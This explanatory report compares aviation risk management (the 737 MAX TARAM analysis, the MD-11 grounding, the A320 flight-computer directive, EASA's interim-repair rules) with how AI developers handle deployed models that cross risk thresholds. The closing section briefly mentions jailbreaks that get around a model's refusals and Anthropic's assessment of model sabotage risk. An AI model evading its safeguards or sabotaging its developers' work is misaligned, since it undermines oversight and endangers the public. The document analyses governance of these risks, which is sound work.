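The repair plan passed by a small margin. Expected deaths would have reached the limit if three crews in 200 had failed instead of two, a difference too small for any engineer to detect by asking colleagues.

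A simulator trial would have helped, although it could not have quickly confirmed a crew failure rate of 1 in 100. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 crews with no failures. But even a small trial can expose a very bad assumption. If half of all crews failed, a trial of five crews would have a 97% chance of including at least one failure.

### From the assessment to the grounding

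Between the two crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, which brought the fleet to 387. Stopping deliveries after the Lion Air crash would have reduced the fleet's flying over those months by about a quarter.

The FAA and Boeing were also negotiating over pilot training for the revised software. Boeing proposed the least demanding kind, written material, and argued that MCAS did not affect the knowledge or skills pilots needed. On March 1, 2019, the head of the FAA board responsible for MAX training agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that the software change might require more than that. The tests were scheduled for March 13.

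Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and killed all 157 people aboard. A faulty sensor reading had again triggered MCAS.

At first, the FAA did not think it had enough evidence to ground the fleet. A later review of this delay by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was waiting for more detailed data and had not overridden recommendations from its own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. The FAA completed another TARAM analysis on March 12 and grounded the MAX the next day with what its *737 RTS Summary* (2022) calls an Emergency Order of Prohibition.

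By then the fleet had flown about 850,000 hours, or 283 aircraft-years at 3,000 hours a year. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* gives an unofficial industry estimate of two catastrophic accidents per million flights. That rate is probably too low, because a million flights in 850,000 hours would average less than an hour each.

Two crashes in 850,000 hours is a rate of 2.4 per million hours, slightly above the level at which EASA sees grounding as the only option. The FAA's limit on individual risk is several times higher and would have allowed passenger flights. Its limit on fleet risk was much stricter here, since a fleet of 387 aircraft with that crash rate would reach three expected deaths in about two days.

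### The estimate, the limit and the decision

The risk estimate failed first, probably because the FAA underestimated how often crews would fail to recover from a false activation. The FAA's figures predict 1.1 false activations in the roughly 107 aircraft-years the fleet flew between the AD and the second crash, which is close to what happened. But they predict only 0.011 crashes, or about a 1 in 90 chance of one. If half of all crews had failed to recover, the chance would have been about 44%.

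The numerical limit was strict enough, and a stricter formula would not have protected passengers, because the FAA's estimate of the crash rate was far too low. Based on one crash in 510,000 hours, a fleet of 280 aircraft would have reached three expected deaths in three and a half days, and the European method would have allowed the fleet to keep flying for an average of about nine days. Based on the FAA's estimate of one crash in 28 million hours, the European method would have allowed about 17 months.

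The decision was also poor, even given what the FAA knew in December. The recent crash did not fit the estimated crash frequency, and the result depended on how crews would respond, which was uncertain. The released worksheet lists one calculated value beside each guideline, with no range. The board could have asked for a second calculation with more pessimistic assumptions about crews, which would have taken minutes and shown that the plan exceeded the limit.

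Short of grounding the fleet, the FAA could have named MCAS in a revised AD, required simulator training, or asked Boeing to pause deliveries. It is uncertain whether those measures would have prevented the second crash, but they would at least have given the assumption about crews a better basis.

### The FAA's defense

Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in August 2019, defended the decision at a House hearing that December. He described the agency as data-driven, said no number of accidents was acceptable, and argued that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it did the analysis. According to FlightGlobal, he also said the TARAM was meant to determine how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS.

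The 15 crashes were an estimate of what would happen if nobody corrected the defect, and the FAA never intended to leave it uncorrected. Critics who treat that figure as a forecast that the agency accepted misunderstand the method.

His argument about the root cause is much weaker. In written answers after the hearing, Dickson said the FAA had known after the Lion Air accident that a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down. The full investigation took a year, but the FAA understood the defect well enough to start redesigning the system.

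Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's top safety official, defended the reliance on pilots. He told House investigators that flight decks are designed around pilot intervention and that work on the software change had begun immediately after the first accident. He saw no serious red flag in using a single sensor. Relying on pilots is sound for emergencies that crews have shown they can handle, but the FAA had little evidence that they could handle this one.

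Boeing said that its own TARAM analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both organizations had followed the established process. That may well be true, but the agreement doesn't support the assumption about crews that both analyses shared, since they would have agreed even if it was wrong.

### The House committee's criticism

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused the FAA and Boeing of gambling with the public's safety. It called the assumption that 99 of 100 crews would respond correctly a "gross over estimation", mainly because a Boeing test pilot had failed to react in time. It also criticized the growth of the fleet, since each new unrepaired aircraft added to the risk.

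The committee also criticized the FAA over who had known about the December analysis. Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details. On February 14, 2019, he had briefed the committee's leaders on the Lion Air accident, which the FAA described as a "one-off". The FAA later refused to tell the committee which senior officials had known about the analysis or to hand over its internal messages about it.

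In a draft review from February 2019, the FAA reexamined how it had certified MCAS and found no violation by Boeing. Boeing had reached the same conclusion in December 2018. It acknowledged, however, that its main failure analysis had not covered false data from a single sensor, and that it had not redone the analysis after changing MCAS during flight tests. The committee concluded that the rules needed to be fixed if an aircraft that complied with them could crash twice in five months.

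The report is persuasive about the crew assumption and the lack of disclosure, but it is less careful with the numbers. It emphasizes the forecast of 15 crashes rather than the estimate for the repair period, which was the one that mattered in deciding whether to keep the planes flying. A reader could conclude that the FAA ignored the first figure, when it actually trusted a reassuring estimate for the next few months.

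### What the National Academies found

In 2020 Congress passed a law requiring an independent review of TARAM. Tarek Milleron, whose niece died in the Ethiopian crash, had pushed for the review. The FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 analysis with the expert reviewers, so their report evaluates the method but does not cover what went wrong in the MAX case.

The National Academies made 13 recommendations for improving the method, with deadlines of 6 to 18 months.

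The National Academies found that most TARAM inputs come without any measure of uncertainty and that the resulting error could be large enough to mislead decisions. Staff in Seattle who tested different assumptions had no guidance on which values to try. The report recommends quantifying uncertainty where practical and writing down how decision-makers should account for it. It cites nuclear power and space exploration as fields with suitable methods already in place.

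In the MAX case, doubling one input was enough to show that the conclusion was fragile, so a full uncertainty analysis would have been helpful but unnecessary.

TARAM had no apparent way to assess how likely crews are to make errors in a particular situation. The National Academies want the FAA to work with airlines, manufacturers and other regulators to measure how pilots, cabin crew and mechanics perform in many situations, and to maintain the data for risk analysis.

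This would give engineers a better starting point than the opinions of a few colleagues, but new kinds of failure also need their own simulator trials. For MCAS, data on ordinary stabilizer failures would have made crews look more reliable than they were, and might have led engineers to the wrong answer.

The report recommends new tools that would let analysts trace how a software function might contribute to an accident. These tools would use the manufacturer's certification work, including its fault trees and the level of rigor applied in developing the software. The report also recommends that the FAA consider calculating the risk of common cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once, instead of leaving them to the review board's judgment.

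The MAX shows a limit of this approach. MCAS responded to a false reading as designed, so measuring how often the software malfunctioned would not have revealed the danger. Boeing's certification analysis had also left out the critical sensor failure, and reusing that analysis would have repeated the omission in the later risk assessment.

The FAA had no agreements guaranteeing it timely data from manufacturers, suppliers and airlines. Some of the sources its engineers used were outdated, and the handbook did not always specify which ones to use. The National Academies recommend formal agreements on what data each company collects and shares. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator who served on the panel, considered this the most important recommendation. If such agreements had covered simulator results as well as service data, the FAA could have received the results of the 2012 simulator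 test.

The National Academies report recommends only that the FAA study whether outside experts should review its analyses of significant safety issues and the decisions based on them. Because the FAA had just one recognized TARAM expert and no formal training program, the report also recommends that the agency designate several experts, train both engineers and managers, and start a research program.

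The FAA's orders conflicted on which risk process took priority, and some of the practical guidance existed only in the Seattle office's manual. The report calls for consistent national guidance on how to combine TARAM results with other safety principles. It also says the FAA's administrator and senior staff must know and understand the results for serious defects. Bahrami's testimony suggests this did not happen with the MAX. None of the 13 recommendations would require the FAA to publish individual assessments. The public saw the MAX worksheet only because Congress obtained it.

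### The FAA's response and the 2025 draft

When the review came out, the FAA welcomed outside scrutiny and promised to study the report carefully. The inspector general later made recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all seven. According to HSToday, they include updating the TARAM handbook with current safety data and documenting how the agency makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet. AVweb reports that the inspector general also found a lack of quantifiable data on human factors.

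The 2025 draft handbook adopts some of the National Academies' recommendations. It appeared more than a year after their deadline for guidance on uncertainty.

| Recommendation | What the draft does |
|---|---|
| Quantify uncertainty | Recommends varying one or two inputs, but does not require it |
| Set out how uncertainty affects decisions | Leaves this to the review board's judgment |
| Measure how reliably crews respond | Names human reliability as an input to vary, with no section on estimating it |
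| Use certification fault trees | Allows it when other data are lacking |
| Analyze software reliability | Has no section on it |
| Agree on data sharing with industry | Says manufacturers "may assist" with data and analyses |
| Study independent peer review | Has no section on it |
| Train more experts | Names an FAA office that engineers can consult |

Some recommendations, such as training engineers and signing data agreements, do not belong in a handbook because the FAA could carry them out without mentioning them there. It already requires a specialist who did not work on an analysis to review it, but that specialist can be a colleague in the same agency.

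The largest gap in the FAA's draft is its treatment of crews. An engineer could still choose 1 in 100 after asking a few pilots, skip the optional sensitivity study, and comply with the guidance.

The draft's lower limit for preventing a second accident, one expected death, would have made more difference. The 2018 worksheet apparently used the ordinary limit of three. Under the FAA's assumption about crews, 280 aircraft would have reached one expected death after about nine weeks, in early February 2019.

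## When authorities ground, restrict or set a deadline

After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA relied on a crew procedure and let the fleet keep flying. Seven years later, it grounded the MD-11, an old three-engine freighter, four days after one crashed and before anyone knew why. Later that month, European and American authorities ordered airlines to change a flight-control computer on thousands of Airbus A320s before their next flight. Other recent defects have led only to a new limit in the pilots' manual or to a proposal open for public comment.

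| Aircraft or engine | Number affected | Evidence when the authority acted | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-11 and related types (2025) | 167 in the US | One crash, cause unknown | No flight until inspected and repaired |
| A320 family (2025) | About 6,000 worldwide | One brief loss of altitude, probable source identified | Change the computer or its software before the next flight |
| 737 MAX engine inlet (2023) | 1,187 worldwide | Flight tests, no incidents in service | Limit on how crews use the anti-ice system |
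| 767 freighter cargo fittings (2026) | Certain 767-300Fs | A supplier's notice about suspect titanium | Proposed test or replacement |
| Trent 700 fan blades (2026) | One batch of blades | A report of a faulty repair | Proposed removal of the batch |

### The MD-11, grounded with the cause unknown

UPS flight 2976, an MD-11, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, on November 4, 2025, when its left engine and the pylon holding it to the wing broke off. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. UPS had already parked its other MD-11s when the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on November 8, according to AVweb's *FAA Grounds the MD-11*.

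Six days later the FAA extended the order to the DC-10 and MD-10, which have a similar engine mount. The published version, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2025), prohibits flight until the operator has inspected the aircraft and made any repairs using an FAA-approved method. The agency had not yet approved a method, so the order had no end date. The FAA said the cause was still under investigation and did not estimate how likely another accident was. The order covered 167 aircraft on the US register, though FreightWaves' *Part that broke in UPS cargo jet crash had history of failure* reports that FedEx, UPS and Western Global had to park more than 60.

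Operators needed the FAA's specific approval even to fly an empty aircraft to a repair base. That was reasonable for this defect, since most of the people killed in Louisville had been on the ground.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the failure to a bearing in the engine mount. According to its *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, cracks grew all the way around the bearing's outer ring until it split in two. The bearing sat inside two lugs, metal fittings with a hole for the bolt that attaches the engine mount to the wing. After the ring split, the lugs no longer shared the load evenly, and both eventually cracked and broke.

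Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that UPS inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s and found that three had fractured rings, the damage that had started the accident. Inspectors also found a similar flaw in a DC-10.

In May 2026, after six months, the FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning the MD-11 to service. Operators must fit a new bearing before flying and replace it every 4,000 cycles (a cycle is one takeoff and landing), according to WTOP News' *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026). The interval leaves some margin, at least against one early case from 2007, in which an aircraft had a fractured ring and a cracked lug after 6,058 cycles.

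FedEx had said the MD-11 grounding could cost it up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. BNN Bloomberg's *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reports that FedEx has resumed flying the MD-11 and plans to retire it by 2032. UPS retired its MD-11s instead of returning them to service. The NTSB had not finished its investigation a year after the crash.

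### Ten earlier fractures and no directive

The NTSB found ten earlier failures of the bearing. Operators had reported seven of them to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both. They had not reported one of the ten to either.

Boeing, which took over responsibility for the MD-11 in 1997, reviewed a 2007 case of a cracked lug in an engine mount and told the FAA it was "not a safety issue". Its engineers reasoned that one lug would hold the engine if the other failed, that the crack was barely growing, and that mechanics who looked at the mount every 30 months would notice a broken bearing. Boeing designed a bearing without the groove where the cracks started and recommended it in a service letter, which airlines are free to ignore. The letter did not mention the cracked lug, and UPS decided that it did not need to act.

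McDonnell Douglas, the original manufacturer, had once judged the same failure more severely. Its 1980 bulletin called the failure a "safety of flight condition", according to Jeff Guzzetti, the former investigator who served on the National Academies panel (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Ten fractures without a crash were also weak evidence that a fracture was harmless. If each fracture had a one-in-four chance of causing a crash, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing ten fractures and no crash. Boeing's conclusion therefore depended almost entirely on its belief that the second lug would hold.

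The FAA had even less information, with only four reports. Brian Knaup, who manages the FAA branch responsible for defects in service, explained why these caused no concern, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing-maintained plane flaw found 10 other times, NTSB finds*. Airlines report more than 20,000 problems with Boeing aircraft every year. The FAA would look for a trend in cockpit smoke, which airlines report about 100 times a year, but not in four broken bearings over 14 years.

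A count of reports is a poor test for a rare failure in a small fleet, because it measures how often a defect occurs, not how likely it is to cause an accident. Four failures in a part that holds an engine to a wing can matter more than a hundred cases of smoke, most of which have minor causes. Melanie Violette, an FAA advisor, testified that the agency might well have reached a different conclusion if it had known about the cracked lug in 2007.

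At Boeing's request, the FAA later raised the limit for the engine mount's first special structural check from 19,900 cycles to 29,260. The aircraft that crashed had flown 21,043 cycles, so the original limit would have required mechanics to make the check before the crash.

### Acting before the risk is calculated

The FAA's draft policy statement lets staff issue an AD before anyone has done a TARAM calculation. The MD-11 is a good example of why the agency allows this.

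On November 8, the FAA did not know what the defect was, so an engineer could only have guessed the frequency and conditional probability needed for the formula, and the result would have been no more informative than those guesses. The FAA also did not know which other aircraft types shared the problem, so it did not add the DC-10 and MD-10 to the order until six days later.

The engineer could more usefully have turned the question around and asked how safe the aircraft would have to be for the FAA to let them fly. Suppose 60 MD-11s had stayed in service for the six months it took to approve a repair, each at a rate of 3,000 hours a year:

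Flight hours in six months: 60 × 1,500 = 90,000

FAA limit for the control program: 0.02 weighted events

Highest acceptable crash rate: 0.02 ÷ 90,000 ≈ 1 in 4.5 million hours

This assumes that a crash kills everyone aboard and nobody on the ground. Because the cause was unknown, nobody could have shown that a second crash was that unlikely, so the FAA could tell without a precise estimate that it lacked the evidence to keep the fleet flying.

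The grounding also produced the data that a risk calculation would have required. There were 15 known cases: ten earlier fractures, four damaged mounts that inspectors found afterwards, and the one mount whose failure ended in a crash. At one crash per 15 cases, the three damaged UPS aircraft alone represented 0.2 expected crashes, ten times the FAA's limit. This ratio is rough. Unreported fractures would lower it, and it might have been higher if mechanics had not found the damaged mounts. But it supports the decision to ground the aircraft.

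The FAA grounded the MD-11, the most drastic remedy, although its numerical guidelines would have given little reason to treat a freighter with three pilots so strictly. Several of the limits that apply during a control program protect only passenger flights.

An authority that grounds aircraft after every unexplained accident will sometimes ground a safe fleet, and airlines will lose a lot of money. In 1979, authorities around the world grounded 274 DC-10s after an engine fell off one of them. They let the type fly again after investigators found that mechanics had damaged the aircraft with a forklift while refitting the engine. That finding does not make the grounding a mistake, since nobody could have ruled out a design defect on the first day.

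A risk calculation becomes more important once aircraft are grounded, because the authority must then decide when they may fly again. When the FAA announced the MD-11's return, it referred to an "extensive review" but gave no figure for the remaining risk.

### The A320, corrected before its next flight

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots and descended for several seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025). Airbus traced the event to a possible malfunction in the elevator aileron computer, which controls the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reports that Airbus found intense solar radiation could corrupt data the computer needed. In the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to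 break the aircraft.

EASA issued an emergency AD on November 28, effective the next day, and the FAA issued its own at the same time. Operators had to replace or modify the computer before the next flight. They could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

For newer aircraft, the fix was essentially to restore the previous software. Mechanics could do this between flights in a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Some older aircraft needed new hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labor per aircraft, or $255, plus an unknown cost for parts. The order covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, but only about 550 were in a configuration that might need the change.

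The A320 and MD-11 orders are legally almost the same, since both forbid flight until the operator has made a correction. Airbus had a correction ready, so an A320 could be back in service the same day, but the MD-11 stayed on the ground for six months because Boeing did not have one.

Nobody has published an estimate of the risk from the A320 defect, but EASA's method gives short deadlines for a fleet this large even if the risk is moderate. If the risk were 1 in 10 million per flight hour, a small fleet would have an average of six months to fix each aircraft. For 6,000 aircraft, the limit on fleet risk cuts that average to 167 flight hours per aircraft, or about three weeks. If the risk were 1 in a million, the larger fleet would have an average of 17 flight hours per aircraft, or two days.

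Airbus and EASA took 29 days to get from the incident to the order. At 3,000 hours a year each, 6,000 aircraft would have flown about 1.4 million hours in that time. If the risk was 1 in 10 million per hour, the expected number of catastrophes before the order was 0.14, which is more than the 0.1 that EASA allows for an entire repair campaign. Passengers therefore faced far more risk during the investigation than during the repairs. That was hard to avoid, because Airbus first had to work out that the computer was involved, but it is a good reason to measure investigation time as carefully as repair time.

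EASA acted before it was certain that the computer was at fault. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which replaced the original order in July 2026, still calls the computer a "possible contributing factor". It keeps the original requirements but also lets airlines install later approved computers. EASA published a draft for public comment in April, five months after airlines had complied with the original order.

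It is harder to say what EASA would have done if no earlier software had existed. Grounding 6,000 aircraft for months over one brief descent would have disrupted air travel worldwide, so the agency might have restricted flights during strong solar radiation instead. A quick correction let EASA avoid that choice. The defect would have been equally dangerous to passengers, however, whether the correction took three hours or three months.

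### The 737 MAX inlet, where crews can avoid the danger

In June 2023, the FAA learned of a different problem with the 737 MAX. The engine anti-ice system sends hot air into the inlet, the ring-shaped housing at the front of the engine. Flight tests and analysis showed that if crews left the system on for more than five minutes in dry air, certain combinations of altitude, temperature and engine power could overheat the inlet until it failed. According to The Independent, the FAA warned that pieces of the inlet could break a window or hit other parts of the aircraft and cause pilots to lose control.

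In August, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive that required airlines to add the five-minute limit to their flight manuals. It affected 1,187 aircraft worldwide, 402 of them in the US, according to ch-aviation's *FAA flags issue with certain B737 MAX engine inlets* (2023). Airlines had to comply before they could comment on it. Aviation Week's *Boeing Redesigning 737 MAX Nacelle Part Following Anti-Ice Testing Discovery* reports that Boeing began redesigning the part.

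The FAA was again relying on pilots as the only protection until Boeing finished a redesign, an approach that had failed with the MAX's flight-control software. The inlet, however, overheats only if the crew leave a system on, and they have five minutes to turn it off, whereas the software could endanger a crew without any action on their part and left them only seconds to respond. The service record was also much better. Crews had been flying without the five-minute limit, and the FAA knew of no incidents in service that it could link to the overheating.

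Crews can still forget to turn off the anti-ice system after they leave cloud, perhaps during a busy descent. At 3,000 hours a year per aircraft, the fleet would fly about 3.6 million hours annually, so if crews forgot once in 10,000 hours, they would exceed the limit about 360 times a year. Whether this is tolerable depends on how often an overheated inlet fails, which Boeing can test. With the flight-control software, the uncertain step was the crew's reaction, which the FAA had not tested.

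A flight-manual limit is quick and cheap to introduce, but also easy to leave in place. Airlines lose almost nothing while they wait for the new part, so neither they nor the manufacturer is under much pressure to finish the permanent fix. The grounding of the MD-11, by contrast, put Boeing and FedEx under a lot of pressure to finish one.

The FAA has required manual changes in response to failures as well as overheating. *Airworthiness Directives; Dassault Aviation Airplanes* (2026) requires one for the Falcon 2000EX business jet, after two main electrical circuits, each powered by a different generator, failed at the same time on approach.

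### Defects that an inspection can find

Most defects get no news coverage, and for many of them the authority has time to propose an order, take comments and set a deadline. This works best when someone can identify exactly which parts are defective.

In February 2026, the FAA proposed an order for some Boeing 767 freighters because a supplier had found that the titanium in certain cargo fittings might not match its certificates. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) would let operators either replace the fittings or test the metal with an X-ray device and keep the fittings that pass.

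A June 2026 proposal from the FAA (2026) would require operators to remove a whole batch of fan blades from Rolls-Royce Trent 700 engines. The blades had been repaired in a way that did not follow the approved design, which made them more likely to crack. Records identify the affected blades, and replacing them is safer than checking repeatedly for cracks that may start at any time.

The 737 MAX inlet also had a defect of this kind. On some inlets, fasteners on the anti-ice duct were too loose, and in March 2023 the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023) required airlines to find the affected inlets by serial number and inspect them. The FAA could not deal with the overheating in the same way, because any inlet of that design could overheat and an inspection would find nothing wrong until after the damage had happened.

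If the problem can develop later, mechanics have to repeat the inspection. The FAA first ordered repeated inspections of certain air tubes in Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines in directive 2023-26-04, which it replaced in June 2026, according to its *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce Deutschland Ltd & Co KG Engines* (2026).

Repeating an imperfect inspection can make it fairly reliable. Suppose a crack takes 1,000 flights to grow from visible to dangerous, and a mechanic has an 80% chance of seeing it at each inspection. One inspection during that time misses 20% of cracks. Two inspections, 500 flights apart, miss only 4%, provided the second still has an 80% chance of finding a crack the first one missed.

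The MD-11 shows why that last condition matters, since repeating an inspection doesn't help if mechanics are looking for the wrong thing. Mechanics had inspected its engine mounts regularly, and Boeing had relied on those inspections when it judged the bearing failures harmless. But the company that maintained the aircraft for UPS said it was required to look for corrosion, not signs of a failed bearing. The bearing is also deep inside the mount, where problems are hard to see without removing the engine.

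### Interim repairs that do not meet the certification rules

A permanent correction sometimes needs several design changes, and the first may be ready long before the last. Before EASA approves a major change to a certified design, the manufacturer normally has to show that the changed aircraft meets the applicable certification requirements. A first change that removed most of the danger but left the aircraft short of those requirements would fail this test, so the aircraft would have to keep flying in its original, more dangerous state or stay on the ground.

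EASA addressed this problem, which it called a "lacuna" in the rules, in a non-binding 2018 certification memorandum, CM-21.A-D-001, *Interpretation to 21.A.3B(c)(1) and 21.A.103(a)(2)(i)*. The memorandum applies only when experience in service reveals a violation that makes the aircraft unsafe, and when the manufacturer will restore compliance through a series of changes that EASA makes mandatory. Each change must contribute to meeting the same requirements. A manufacturer therefore can't use the memorandum to get a new design approved with a known defect.

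EASA treats the rule as satisfied if the partial repair meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer shows that the change makes the affected area of the aircraft safer.
2. The manufacturer identifies the remaining changes needed for full compliance, and EASA accepts both the changes and their timetable.
3. Other measures, such as inspections or operating limits, cover the remaining violation in the meantime.

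For example, suppose a faulty fuel valve adds a risk of 1 in a million per flight hour, and the full correction requires new software and a new valve. The software is ready immediately and removes 80% of the risk, which leaves 2 in 10 million. This is still 200 times the certification target for a catastrophic failure condition. EASA's reaction table would allow an average of 150 hours with no interim repair. If operators take an average of 50 hours to install the software, the calculation becomes:

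Allowance for the campaign: 0.00015

Used before the software is installed: 50 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.00005

Time that the remaining 0.0001 allows: 0.0001 ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁷) = 500 hours

Total time for the new valve: 50 + 500 = 550 hours

The exception is easy to defend, because rejecting the software over the aircraft's remaining violation of the rules would make passengers less safe. But the conditions could be stricter. The first sets no minimum improvement, so a change that removed 5% of the risk would meet it. It also covers only the affected area, so a change that causes a problem elsewhere could be approved unless EASA's normal design review catches it.

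The memorandum does not specify whether the time allowance restarts after each change. If the allowance did restart, the fleet in the example would get another 750 hours after installing the software, 250 more than the original allowance permits. The FAA's engine guidance rules this out, and EASA would be wise to adopt the same rule. The memorandum also does not specify what happens if the manufacturer misses the agreed date for the final change. EASA could then shorten the deadline, add restrictions or ground the aircraft, but by then the airlines' fleet would be partly repaired and still earning money.

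Going back to an earlier approved design can avoid the wait for a new one to be developed and certified. Airlines did this with the Airbus A320 in November 2025, when they replaced faulty software with the version that had been in service before it.

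## What happens when a deployed AI model exceeds a risk threshold

Mechanics had to work on each A320 to restore its earlier software, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch all its users back to an earlier version at once. In judging the danger of misuse, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that small-scale misuse will probably come before large-scale misuse, and that the developer can then "undeploy" a model it offers through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model remotely.

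The developer still has to notice the misuse and decide to act. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), anyone can copy and run them, so nobody can recall the model.

The largest developers have published risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or estimated harm at which they will add safeguards, restrict a model or stop. Most of their rules concern the decision to release a model, and the provisions for models already in use are shorter and vaguer.

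### How a released model comes to exceed a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that could speed up AI development. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and must also have them during development if the model reaches the Critical threshold.

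A model can turn out to be above a threshold without having changed since its release, because someone may later find prompts or tools that get more out of it than the original tests did. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Safeguards can also fail, for instance when users find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals. The developer may also change the model or how people can use it. Under the framework, OpenAI has to reassess the model if a significant change, such as publishing the weights, makes the old assessment unreliable.

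It can be hard to tell which side of a threshold a model is on. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, an ability that was one of its thresholds at the time. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that its judgment was more subjective than it would like. It also published an assessment of the risk that the model would commit sabotage, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

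Developers can change their risk thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists a change to the threshold for automated AI research. A revision may fix a badly worded threshold, but it could also bring a model back under the limit without making it safer. Anyone checking a developer's compliance therefore has to know which version applied on which date.

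### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The framework's most direct rule for deployed models applies when OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected. OpenAI must then check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak that makes ChatGPT give detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. After confirming the report, OpenAI could retrain the model, block such requests with a separate filter, limit the feature to vetted users, or withdraw the model. OpenAI's framework sets no deadline for these steps and no limit on the risk users and the public may face in the meantime. OpenAI lists the time it takes to patch a known jailbreak as a possible measure of how well its safeguards work, but it does not set a maximum.

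If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, OpenAI can ask its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, for an urgent review. The group's chair should also coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership.

The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. This structure allows a quick response, but it also means the person responsible for the company's revenue decides whether to withdraw a product.

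OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That makes sense when a narrow filter works, since a filter may be ready sooner than a retrained model and affects fewer people. But when nobody knows whether the filter works, the same instruction encourages the group to recommend keeping the model available.

The framework does call for rollback procedures, but they are for changes to OpenAI's computer systems, not for models that customers are using.

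### The framework OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to show how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's earlier Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold, defining severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

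These rules are also clearer about reassessing a model after release. When OpenAI judges a model's risks acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. In the EU, it must reassess the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. OpenAI's examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident. It then updates its report on the model "as appropriate".

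For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It may skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, but people may keep using the older model long after the new one is released.

If something goes wrong, OpenAI's response teams follow an internal incident plan. They contain the incident, investigate the cause, and then work on longer-term solutions. OpenAI does not specify when it would take a model out of use, or how long a temporary measure may substitute for a permanent one. It commits to not releasing a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but has no equally firm rule for a released model with the same risk.

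### Anthropic's old rule on interim safeguards

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still includes this commitment.

Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to act promptly to reduce interim risk to an acceptable level if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that were faster or simpler than the permanent safeguards. These could include blocking certain responses, making automated monitoring more sensitive, or switching users to a less capable model for a particular subject.

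The temporary measures had to give the same level of assurance as the permanent ones. If none could, Anthropic had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold until the full safeguards were ready.

The rule had no fixed deadline and little need for one, because it did not allow the extra risk that aviation authorities accept in exchange for a quick repair. Its weakness was that Anthropic decided for itself whether a temporary filter was as good as the permanent safeguard. It is hard to show quickly that the two are equally good, and a company with paying customers has an obvious reason to judge the filter optimistically.

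Anthropic had also described a nonbinding plan for handling new jailbreaks. It would start on a patch at once. If the patch could not go out immediately, Anthropic could reinforce the safety rules in the instructions it gives the model behind the scenes. This stopgap is useful because it requires no retraining, but a jailbreak that defeats the model's training may well defeat an added instruction too.

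### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the risk across all its deployed models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the reports are due every three to six months. Anthropic can also update its assessment of an individual model between reports, under rules it refined in version 3.3, issued in May.

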